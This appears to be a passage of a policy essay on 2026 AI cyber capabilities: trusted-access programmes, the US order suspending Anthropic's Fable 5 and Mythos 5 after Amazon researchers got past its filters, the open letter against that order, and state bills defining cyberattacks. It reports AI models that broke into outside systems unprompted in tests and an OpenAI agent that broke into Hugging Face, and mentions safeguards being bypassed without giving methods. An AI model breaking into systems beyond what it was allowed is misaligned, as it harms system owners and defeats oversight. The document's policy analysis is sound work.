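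| Fairwind (Google) | "Trusted defenders", by unpublished criteria | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and a tool for patching flaws |

Daybreak Blue and Fairwind date from September. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had rated "Critical", the top level of its own cyber-risk scale, and the company limited the model's strongest features to a small group of testers (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)). Google said it was working with more than 650 partners, including large security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

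disclose.io's bulletin *Policy Pulse* complains that neither company has published its eligibility criteria, and that such lists "structurally exclude" independent researchers, small disclosure programmes and volunteers who maintain free software. The first complaint is a matter of fact. The second is an inference, and without the criteria nobody outside the companies can check it. It is too strong for Trusted Access for Cyber, which did admit individuals. It is more plausible for the schemes that guard the most capable models, because the partners that Google names are large firms.

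Someone whom OpenAI would never vet may still benefit from its models through a security vendor. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June the company began letting approved vendors use its models in the services they sell. A small clinic with one IT employee could hire such a vendor, though it would have to pay for the service.

Users who pass the checks can still face some restrictions. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber in November as a model for finding and patching flaws, but said it had trained the model to be more cautious about what users intend (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*).

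### Three weeks in June

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. It set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government a new model up to 30 days before release, and directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 went on general sale with what *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied. Anthropic set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance that a harmful one got through. It also kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get past the filters. That could worry a tester whose requests describe a flaw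 that her client hasn't fixed.

Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, found that its researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and have the model do some security work that the filters were supposed to block. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. According to Fortune (2026), Jassy stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading model, including other companies' models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials.

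On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

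On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter letting "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (quoted by Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The same day OpenAI announced that its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would go only to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI had agreed to this at the government's request but said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

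Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over its other partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July.

### A licence requirement in a private letter

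The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, and the department doesn't have to publish a proposal and invite comments first, as it did for intrusion software in 2015.

The letter gave two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for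 using the regulation against every foreign person.

It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Suppose a Canadian engineer in Boston asks Fable to explain an error in her code. Releasing controlled technology to her would count as an export even in the United States, but she receives only a few paragraphs of text and never sees the model's files. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill now before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think the department doesn't yet have it.

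The department's best reply is that foreign laboratories can copy a model by training on its answers, so access may eventually transfer some of the technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though people can, with difficulty, work backwards from the program to something like its source code.

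Other lawyers were less critical of the government. An article in Lawfare found "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for the order, in contrast to the administration's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later.

### Why the government acted

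Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity, according to Gizmodo, so the government's reasons come from what officials said to reporters and to Congress.

Officials had been uneasy before Amazon called. The White House said that Anthropic had given Mythos to a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic replied that the entity was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without needing to be threatened (Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)). Officials also thought that Anthropic had dismissed Amazon's report, but the source denied that the company had refused to deal with the problem.

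An administration official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar Mythos set, and that any model at that level should go through the government first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, carries out such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026).

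There is a reasonable case for what the government did. If Fable and Mythos are the same model, only the filters keep the public from an ability that Anthropic ranks above that of all but the most skilled human experts. When somebody finds a hole in those filters, learning how large it is may take days. Pausing access for those days does some harm, but less than discovering too late that the hole was large. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, said that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and put Fable back on sale (GDN Online), which is roughly what happened.

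But the order fitted this reasoning badly, because it required a licence for a criminal in Oslo and not for an equally dangerous one in Ohio. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, whom GDN Online quotes alongside experts who favour export controls on advanced models, complained that the order even stopped Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have denied the model to defenders from allied countries while leaving it available to American attackers.

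The government's different treatment of OpenAI also raises questions. *Policy Pulse* reported in July that Britain's AI Security Institute had found ways past GPT-5.6's safeguards, often within hours, that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities. The institute had access that ordinary users lack, but its findings were broader than Amazon's, and OpenAI released the model anyway. The official's remark about Mythos may explain the difference, if the administration judged GPT-5.6 less capable. Senator Mark Warner suspected another motive and pointed to the administration's open hostility to Anthropic (CyberScoop).

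### The open letter of 14 June

Two days after the order, Alex Stamos published an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift it. Stamos used to be head of security at Facebook and is now chief product officer of Corridor, an AI security company. By the morning of 15 June, Cybersecurity Dive had counted 76 signatures from security chiefs, company founders, venture capitalists and researchers.

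Security practitioners were almost entirely absent from the debates over California's two bills, but they organised within a weekend when a government decision took away a tool they could use. They had protested in much the same way when the 2015 export proposal threatened their emails. Many of the signatories also sell security products or services, so they had a commercial interest in keeping strong models on the market.

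The letter makes three main claims:

- **Capability.** Models of the Mythos class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good".
- **Substitutes.** Other models could do what Amazon had got Fable to do, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi 2.7, a Chinese open-weight model.
- **Harm.** The order took the best models from defenders while Chinese developers were only months behind.

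The signatories accepted regulation in principle but set four conditions: it should rest on scientific evidence, come from a democratic process, be enforced fairly and openly, and restrict models only as far as public safety requires. The AI Village, which runs public tests of AI models at the DEF CON hacking conference, helped draft the letter. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* accepts that states may regulate AI companies but objects to a standard of perfect resistance to misuse, because no current model could meet it.

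The claim about substitutes has the best support. Anthropic later tested several weaker models, and all of them could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic wanted its product back, so its tests need some confirmation. Part of it comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and helped to renegotiate the Wassenaar rules on intrusion software. Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she describes the work in it as the finding, fixing and testing that defenders do every day, and argues that removing the model's ability to do this work would make it worse at defence.

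But these tests only show how far Amazon's researchers got, and don't rule out that someone more persistent could have used the same approach to get more out of the model. Anthropic said the method had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, and that nobody had yet found a way to switch off the safeguards in general. Officials had more than the company's word to rely on, because the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, and Kessler said the government makes its own assessments of leading models.

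The claim about capability is weaker than it sounds. Two days after publishing the letter, Stamos told an interviewer that Mythos was "probably the best model for bug finding" and that it was especially good at writing working exploits (Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). He meant that it was the best of several good models. He also distinguished Mythos from Fable. He said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a complete automated attack, and Amazon had not claimed to get that from Fable.

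There is little evidence of harm to defenders in June. Fable had been on sale for three days, and Stamos called it lucky that nobody had yet built important systems on it. Its filters were already so strict that, according to the letter, security people joked about them on launch day. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. The signatories had more reason to worry about what would come next. Axios reported that they feared American companies would try to avoid punishment by removing abilities that defenders rely on.

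### Can a model be replaceable and essential?

Some security people who had no wish to defend the government criticized the letter. Zack Korman, a co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, said the letter contradicted itself. If attackers can easily replace Fable with another model, it seems defenders can too.

A simplified example shows where he is right. Suppose a hospital's software has 100 flaws. Ordinary models find 80 of them, and the best model finds those 80 plus 10 more.

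In the first hypothetical case, a careful hospital uses an ordinary model and fixes all 80 flaws the model finds. An attacker with an ordinary model then finds nothing, but an attacker with the best model finds 10 ways in. The best model is therefore essential to the hospital, and an ordinary one cannot replace it, but only because the best model would also help the attacker.

A more typical hospital might have repaired only 20 of the 80. An attacker with an ordinary model then has 60 ways in, and the best model would raise that to 70. Withholding the best model from the attacker achieves very little, but the hospital doesn't need it much either, since it already has 60 known flaws to fix.

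So both claims can be true of the same hospital only if models do more than find flaws. Defenders, unlike attackers, also have to repair the flaws they find. A model might be ordinary at finding flaws but unusually good at writing a repair, testing it and checking that the laboratory results still load. Such a model would be very valuable to the second hospital but of little use to an intruder. The letter mentions fixing as well as finding, and the AI Village called Fable and Mythos two of the most powerful coding models. This reading makes the letter consistent, but its supporters would have to show that Fable was much better than its rivals at repairs, and three days was too short to find out.

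The signatories could have made their case without calling the model essential. If the order stopped hardly any attackers, because they could use Kimi or GPT-5.5 instead, even a small loss to defenders outweighed the order's benefit.

Korman also pointed out that lifting the order would not give most defenders access to Mythos, since Anthropic restricted it to Glasswing members. The order had cut off other defenders from Fable, which was designed to refuse much of their work.

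Davi Ottenheimer, a veteran of the security field, attacked the letter but also called the order incoherent. In flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse*, he named Moussouris and three other signatories of the letter who had earlier written or contributed to an April paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. That paper warned companies to prepare urgently for attacks by models like Mythos. He accused the industry of exaggerating the threat when it sold services and playing it down when the government took a product away.

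The two documents are easier to reconcile than Ottenheimer allows, because someone can believe that many models will soon be dangerous and also that banning one of them is pointless. He expected this reply and answered that the April paper had named Anthropic's model on page after page. His better point is that the April paper treated AI code review as a form of attack, while the June letter said it should not count as offensive. Neither label fits every case, because the hospital's tester and an intruder would both ask a model to review the portal's code.

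### Does checking the user work?

A filter cannot verify a user's claim to have permission, so vetting checks users outside the conversation. If the tester's firm proves to a developer that it is a real security company, she can ask for her dozen lines of code without convincing a filter each time. The developer also knows whose access to suspend if she misuses it. No list of forbidden words can do this. Of the methods companies now use, vetting seems the most promising for professional testers.

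Vetting a firm doesn't establish that each of its tests is authorised. A tester gets the same code whether she aims it at the hospital that hired her or at another one. The developer could ask for the client's signed authorisation before each test, but that would be slow for everyone and would reveal to the developer which hospitals were about to be tested.

Checks on organisations can also go wrong, as the dispute over the telecoms company showed. Anthropic had strong reasons to be careful, but it admitted the company to its most restricted programme and then had to remove it. The two sides disagree about how serious this was.

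People outside the schemes face a different burden. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program that many other programs use to move data across the internet. He found that only one of five flaws Mythos had identified was valid, *Policy Pulse* reported in September. Five reports are too few to judge the model by, but somebody had to examine the four mistaken ones, and volunteer maintainers may receive many more reports from organisations whose models they cannot use.

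On 4 June, before the export order, Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told a House panel that the president's executive order created a "tiered regime". He warned that companies in good standing with the administration could get the newest security tools while the rest stayed exposed. Three weeks later, both OpenAI and Anthropic were supplying new models only to customers the government had approved. This was close to what he had described, although the restriction on GPT-5.6 Sol lasted only two weeks and nobody has shown that political favour decided which customers were approved. Guariglia also worried that the government might use its early access to find flaws and keep them secret for its own spying.

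A company can also withdraw access without explanation. In August, researchers said OpenAI had revoked their limited access under Trusted Access for Cyber, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. The account is second-hand and doesn't include the number of people affected. OpenAI was tightening its safeguards after its agent had broken into Hugging Face, so it may have had good reasons. But a tester who lost access in the middle of a job would have been left without her main tool.

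That month OpenAI also offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many of them had complained of high refusal rates. On 27 August OpenAI published a joint industry letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, which asks governments to expand trusted access programmes faster, above all for suppliers of critical infrastructure, and to widen access for other defenders. It proposes that hospitals, water utilities and local governments get capable models and authorised testing "through trusted security providers and partners".

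If companies and governments did this, many hospitals would be safer. The hospital's tester would benefit if her employer became one of the trusted providers. A researcher working alone would gain less. The letter calls for developers to share tools with open-source maintainers, but it includes no request that they publish their criteria, explain rejections or allow appeals. Its supporters are organisations, including companies that sell models or security services and would gain customers from wider access.

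Europe is considering a public alternative. In July the European Commission promised that it and ENISA would draw up a "blueprint for structured access" to advanced cyber abilities. A public body could publish its criteria and hear appeals, which private companies have so far not done for their most restricted models. It could also be slower, and it would still depend on American companies agreeing to supply the models.

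### An executive order is not a frontier AI law

Lutnick used existing export powers to issue the June order against a single company. The order did not come from any frontier AI bill, and the cyber triggers in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act played no part in it.

Those triggers would not have covered Amazon's finding. SB 53's cyber clause applies only to attacks without meaningful human supervision, and Amazon's researchers were directing the model. Nobody was hurt, and nothing suggests that the flaws could have caused a billion dollars of damage. California also can't order a company to withdraw a model because somebody got past its filters. The statutes' high thresholds would have been a real protection here, though disclose.io finds them of limited comfort to researchers.

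The episode does support one part of the case against the statutes. disclose.io could only infer that legal pressure makes a company's filters stricter, but Anthropic has now described this happening. It worked closely with the government on a new filter, which blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admits that the filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It might have tightened the filter without that pressure, since developers often do so after someone gets past one. But it had called Amazon's findings minor on 12 June, and would have had less reason to accept the disruption to ordinary users.

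The pressure was far greater than any that SB 53 applies. The government had cut off two new products within hours and gave no written standard for restoring them. Stamos contrasted this with the grounding of an aircraft, where the maker knows which rule it broke and what it has to repair. Under the RAISE Act, a developer that loosened a filter and broke its own framework would risk a fine, which it could contest in court. Anthropic's reaction to the cutoff therefore doesn't show how companies will react to the threat of a fine.

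The administration calls its testing voluntary, but in July Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the process. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the administration completed the testing framework by its August deadline, but the benchmark that decides which models count as "covered" is classified. A developer that wants to avoid another shutdown therefore has to guess how much cyber ability is too much, and the safest choice is to block more.

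HackerOne's Ilona Cohen criticised a different part of the executive order. She feared that the Treasury's clearinghouse would work "like a committee", collecting reports without getting flaws fixed. She did not object to the government's role, but wanted it to be more useful to the people who fix them.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. A statute could meet that request and all four conditions in Stamos's letter, but the model could still refuse the hospital tester's requests, because none of the conditions covers whether a system's owner has agreed to a test.

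## Writing authorisation into the law: the bills of 2026

Connecticut's frontier AI law defines a cyberattack partly by whether the system's owner gave permission. In its August 2026 survey, *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, disclose.io found no other state measure that does this and urged drafters elsewhere to copy the wording. The definition is an improvement for testers, but Connecticut attached it to a section that requires little of developers, and a company cannot tell from any definition whether the person typing a request has permission.

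### Ten measures, three kinds of wording

disclose.io read the measures to see whether any of them asks who authorised access to a system. None puts a duty on security researchers or creates an offence for them. But none gives them a safe harbour for authorised testing that uses an AI model. Several of the texts mention "good faith", but only in connection with developers' public statements or employees who report wrongdoing.

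| Measure | What it covers on cyberattacks | Position |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Attacks by a model that nobody meaningfully supervises | In force since January 2026 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | The same, with a definition that requires a lack of authorisation | In force since October 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same as California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same as California | Takes effect in January 2027 |
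| Massachusetts S 3228 / H 5576 | The same as California, in the Senate's version | In a conference of the two chambers since 30 July |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Attacks "conducted by or assisted by" a model | In a House committee since 19 March |
| Illinois HB 3506 | The same as Michigan | In the House Rules Committee since April 2025 |
| New Jersey A 5275 / S 4446 | Crimes by a model acting alone, without naming cyberattacks | Not yet law |
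| New York S 10373 | Outside verification of developers' compliance | In a Senate committee |
| New York S 10456 | Minimum standards for safety frameworks | In a Senate committee |

The six bills are described as they stood on 24 August. Most have little time left, because New York's session and Michigan's two-year session both end at the close of December. A bill that dies in committee would have to start again in 2027. A restart may suit researchers, because a definition is easiest to change before anyone has voted on it. In Pennsylvania, two representatives promised a frontier AI bill in a memo they circulated on 13 August, which opens by describing an AI-enabled cyberattack, but they had not yet written the bill's text.

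### "Assisted by" in Michigan

Representative Sarah Lightner introduced Michigan's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) in June. It requires large developers to plan for "critical risks", meaning foreseeable risks of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. One possible cause is "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". The bill doesn't define "cyberattack", and it covers an attack whether or not a person was in charge.

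disclose.io concludes that any help from a model is enough, so a model that tidied up an intruder's notes would have assisted the attack. The text may be narrower than that. A later item in the same list deals with harm inflicted by "an intervening individual", and counts it only if the developer's activities made it "substantially easier or more likely". If that limit applies to everyone who attacks with a model's help, tidying notes would not count. But Lightner's bill presents the limit as a fourth kind of incident, when it seems to belong as a condition on the other three, and a developer's lawyers could not rely on it.

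The bill also has no exclusion for public information. In California, a model's output doesn't count if much the same information is available elsewhere. A Michigan developer whose model repeated a published exploit would have to argue that repeating it didn't make anything substantially easier.

These differences matter because the duties are fairly heavy. A developer would have to publish a safety protocol and follow it, report on its risk assessments at least every 90 days, and hire an auditor every year. The auditor's published report would list every time the developer broke its own protocol, and a violation could cost up to $1 million. If a protocol promised to block requests for exploits and an engineer quietly let testers through, the report would list that as a breach.

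The Illinois bill with the same wording, HB 3506, does mention researchers. The Illinois General Assembly text lists developers' actions that help "artificial intelligence safety and security researchers" do their work as one of the things that provide "important societal benefits". "Researchers" here probably means people who study AI models, not people who test hospitals' security, and a statement of benefits puts no duty on anyone. Illinois has since enacted the narrower SB 315.

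### What Connecticut's definition covers

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) keeps California's clause about unsupervised attacks and adds a two-part definition of "cyberattack". Someone or something must access a computer, a network or the information on it "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", and must also "impair the integrity or availability" of data or a system.

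The hospital tester's work is not a cyberattack as long as she keeps to her signed scope, because it doesn't meet the first part of the definition. The patient who checks the portal flaw on a relative's account has no permission from the hospital, but he only reads a result and impairs nothing, so his check doesn't meet the second part. The definition therefore protects some uninvited research as well as authorised tests, a benefit that disclose.io doesn't mention.

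The definition also leaves out some real attacks. An intruder's agent that copied 200,000 patients' records and changed none of them would have impaired neither integrity nor availability. A draft of the European code of practice avoided this gap by including confidentiality. Connecticut's act might still cover the copying, because its clause extends to unsupervised conduct that would be theft if a person did it, but lawyers could dispute whether copying a record is theft. An agent that knocked a public website offline by flooding it with traffic would impair availability, but its access might count as authorised because anybody is allowed to visit the site. A state that copied the whole definition would import both gaps. disclose.io asks other states to adopt only the words about authorisation, which they could combine with a broader description of the damage.

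The definition is in section 2 of the act, which deals with whistleblowers. Developers may not punish employees for reporting certain dangers, and by January 2027 large developers must give staff who deal with catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report them. The penalty is at most $1,000 per violation. Section 2 does not require developers to publish a safety framework, although disclose.io writes that Connecticut does. The law firm Faegre Drinker's summary, *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026), describes the act's frontier provisions as whistleblower protections. The definition therefore helps determine which employee warnings the law protects, and section 2 gives developers no reason to add or remove a filter.

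Section 1, on subscriptions, may help researchers more. Since October, a company that sells an AI subscription to a Connecticut resident has had to disclose the key terms in writing before taking payment. It must include any "quantitative or qualitative limitations" it may impose, including those based on what the customer does. It must also disclose whether it has discretion to reduce or remove functions. An independent researcher in Hartford could reasonably expect the notice to include a filter that blocks help with exploits. The section covers only individuals, so it doesn't help a testing firm that buys accounts for its staff.

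California and New York could still add a definition to their own acts, though neither has an easy way to do it. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires an annual review of its definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", with the first due by 1 January 2027, but the review does not cover catastrophic risk or cyberattacks. New York's regulator has more freedom, because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, requires it to publish a yearly report from 2028 with any changes to the law that it recommends. A researcher who wanted Connecticut's wording in New York could ask the regulator to recommend it.

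### An outage in the middle of the night

The differences are easier to see when something goes wrong. Suppose the hospital's tester gives an AI agent her signed scope and goes home. At 2:40 a.m., the agent sends a badly formed request to a server on the list to test how it responds. The server crashes, and for 40 minutes the wards can't look up laboratory results, so staff telephone the laboratory instead. Nobody is hurt, and the hospital puts the cost at $60,000.

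| Law or bill | Is the outage a cyberattack? | Does human oversight matter? | Is the threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Undefined, and relevant only if the network is critical infrastructure | No | No: mass casualties or $500 million |
| SB 53 | Undefined, but probably not, because the hospital agreed to the test | Yes | No: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
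| RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 | Yes | No: the same as SB 53 |
| Connecticut | No, if the agent kept within its authorisation | Yes | No: the same as SB 53 |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Undefined, but probably not, for the same reason as SB 53 | No | No: more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |

The thresholds exclude the hospital case under all five texts. The loss would have to be more than 16,000 times larger to reach the figure in SB 53. The text that the California Legislature passed in 2024 had the lowest financial threshold, which was still more than 8,000 times the loss. One hospital's results server might also not qualify as infrastructure under that text, which covered systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on public health "in the state".

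In Connecticut, the answer depends on the wording of the hospital's letter. If the scope just lists the server, the agent had permission to probe it, and the crash was an accident during authorised access. But hospitals often add that testers must not disrupt clinical systems. In that case, the agent arguably accessed the server "in a manner that exceeds granted authorization", and it certainly impaired the server's availability. The crash might then be a cyberattack, although nobody intended it and the agent probed only listed systems. A careful tester would ask the hospital to accept in writing the risk of short outages.

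Suppose instead that the agent finds a password on the results server, uses it to log in to a supplier's computer and crashes that computer. The supplier never agreed to the test, so under Connecticut's text this is plainly a cyberattack. That is the right result, and a rule exempting all security testing would prevent it. A court would probably reach the same result under the other four texts, but it would have to reason from the ordinary meaning of "cyberattack".

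If the tester had stayed at her desk and approved each request, the clauses in California, New York and Connecticut would not apply, but in Michigan her presence would make no difference.

All this concerns how to classify an event after it has happened. A developer assesses its model's abilities months earlier, and those abilities are the same whether or not a hospital has agreed to a test. Connecticut's wording removes only the authorised test from the list of dangers.

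### What the attacks of 2026 add to the case for triggers

Supporters of cyber triggers have much better evidence than they had during the fight over SB 1047. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), from a security newsletter, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into real outside systems in tests disclosed over the summer. In one of Google's cases, the model got in by repeatedly guessing a password. Nobody had told the models to attack these systems. This is a small-scale version of the unsupervised conduct that California's clause describes.

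Existing criminal law may not cover hacking by an AI agent when no person chose the target. At a Senate hearing in September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm suggested replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's incidents. He said the result would read like a criminal indictment with a confession in it. But prosecutors under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and no person at OpenAI had chosen the target. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, who helped write the Justice Department's policy on good-faith research, said he would not be looking at a charge under the act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who works on AI governance, disagreed. He thought only the first company could claim surprise, because after several such incidents the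 others knew what their agents might do.

If Bailey is right, there is a gap for a frontier AI law to fill. Connecticut's definition, which describes only what happened to the computer, shows that a statute can borrow the idea of authorisation from computer crime law without requiring guilty knowledge.

In autumn the reports described attackers using AI. On 19 October, legislators in South Korea questioned the heads of five large banks about a series of AI-assisted attacks, BagheeraAltered notes. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before,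 but not new in kind.

Both sides can use this evidence. Researchers can point to the cheap open models, which filters on commercial services don't affect. They can also point out that the centre thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that testers check whether organisations follow good practice. Supporters of triggers can point to the resold access. Criminals would hardly pay for it if open models met all their needs, and some presumably use resellers because companies have closed their own accounts, though a reseller may simply be cheaper or hide the buyer's name. The proportion of attackers who use open models matters most. Stricter commercial filters would mainly burden defenders if nine attackers in ten used open models, but would be a serious obstacle to crime if only one in ten did.

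People directed the autumn attacks, and California's clause covers only attacks without meaningful human supervision. The strongest argument from these attacks therefore favours Michigan's wording, "assisted by", which would cover the kind of attack that was increasing. A legislator could add that a legislature shouldn't wait for a billion-dollar attack before asking companies to plan for one, that only a few very large companies would have to plan, and that without a common duty the first company to drop its safeguards would win customers, some of them criminals, from the rest.

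Much of this is persuasive, and a bill could act on it and still protect testers by covering only unauthorised attacks that a model conducts or substantially assists. That would cover the human attackers whom California leaves out and exclude the hospital's tester, whom Michigan's text doesn't clearly exclude. disclose.io makes a similar recommendation, asking Michigan's House committee to add Connecticut's words on authorisation to the bill's definition. It calls this the most valuable single fix on its list.

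The drawback is that the law would then list help for human attackers as a danger. A developer that filters a tester's requests under SB 53 is mostly following its own policy, but the combined wording would give it a statutory reason to filter them, because it can't tell the tester from the attackers the law is about. A better description of the danger could therefore make the filters worse unless the law also protected the people they catch by mistake.

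### Three requests, tested against an unverifiable claim

disclose.io makes three requests, to legislators and to companies. Each has to cope with the same fact, which is that a developer sees a sentence claiming permission and has no way to check it.

The first option is to put authorisation into the definition of a cyberattack. This works well when someone reviews the evidence afterwards. For example, a regulator deciding whether the outage was a reportable attack could ask to see the hospital's letter. A filter can't ask for the letter, and it receives the same request however the statute defines a cyberattack. The change would still be worth making because it has no drawbacks and clarifies what the law is meant to prevent, but on its own it would probably not get the tester any more answers.

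The second request is for one sentence in each bill stating that nothing in the act requires a developer to "restrict, refuse or monitor" the use of a model for good-faith security research on systems the user is authorised to test. disclose.io expects legislative staff to object that the acts already don't require this. It agrees, but argues that the sentence would give a company's lawyers something to cite when an auditor asks why the company allows security requests. That question would probably come up under a law like Michigan's, with its annual audits.

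The sentence's main attraction is that it doesn't require the developer to verify anything. A company that already wanted to help testers could do so with less fear of the statute. But the sentence covers only users who really are authorised. If a company believed a false claim of authorisation and helped an intruder break into a hospital's network, the sentence would not protect it, and that is the case its lawyers worry about. disclose.io admits that its clause would not indemnify a developer against claims brought by other people.

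A stronger clause would protect a developer that had made reasonable checks, even if the user turned out to be lying. This would reward developers for checking, which the proposed sentence does not do. Legislators would have to decide which checks were reasonable, and victims of an attack might object to giving up a legal argument against the company that had helped the attacker.

The wording of the new sentence is also ambiguous. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to comply with its own safety framework. If the framework promises to refuse all exploit requests, it is unclear whether the act "requires" the refusal, because the company chose the rule but the statute makes it binding. If the act does require it, the new sentence would release the company from its promise for authorised research; otherwise, the sentence would change nothing until the company rewrote the framework.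 A drafter could avoid the dispute by mentioning frameworks in the sentence.

The disclose.io wording would not help the patient with the portal flaw, because it requires both good faith and authorisation. He may be acting in good faith, but he isn't authorised to test the hospital's system. The wording is narrower in this respect than the Justice Department's charging policy.

In its third request, which needs no legislation, disclose.io asks each developer to publish a policy on researchers' access that explains what "vetted" means, so that someone without an institution behind them can qualify. NIST's draft guidance already recommends accommodations for vetted outside researchers, and disclose.io worries about how such terms will come to be used. New York's S 10373 would give verifiers access to developers' unredacted materials and require the state to accredit those verifiers from 2029.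 The Massachusetts Senate's version calls for an independent evaluation of each catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. Neither bill governs who may use a model, but both rely on organisations with credentials.

This request comes closest to solving the problem, because developers would assess the person rather than the message. Someone who works alone could show a developer a record of flaws that vendors have confirmed, or references from past clients. With a published standard, she would at least know what to collect, but impostors would also know what to forge, so a developer might reasonably keep some of its checks secret. A genuine researcher could also still use a model against a system she has no permission to test.

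A technical check could close part of that last gap. Companies that issue security certificates for websites check that an applicant controls a site by asking the applicant to put a particular file on it. An AI developer could do the same. The hospital would put the file on its portal, and the model would help to test that portal until the file was removed. This would prove the owner's consent without anyone having to read a letter. However, the developer would learn which hospital was about to be tested, the check would not work for machines that can't be reached from the internet, and an intruder who had already taken over the site could put the file there himself. For ordinary web testing, the file would still be far better evidence than a typed claim. A published access policy would be a natural place to offer this check.

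### The federal proposals

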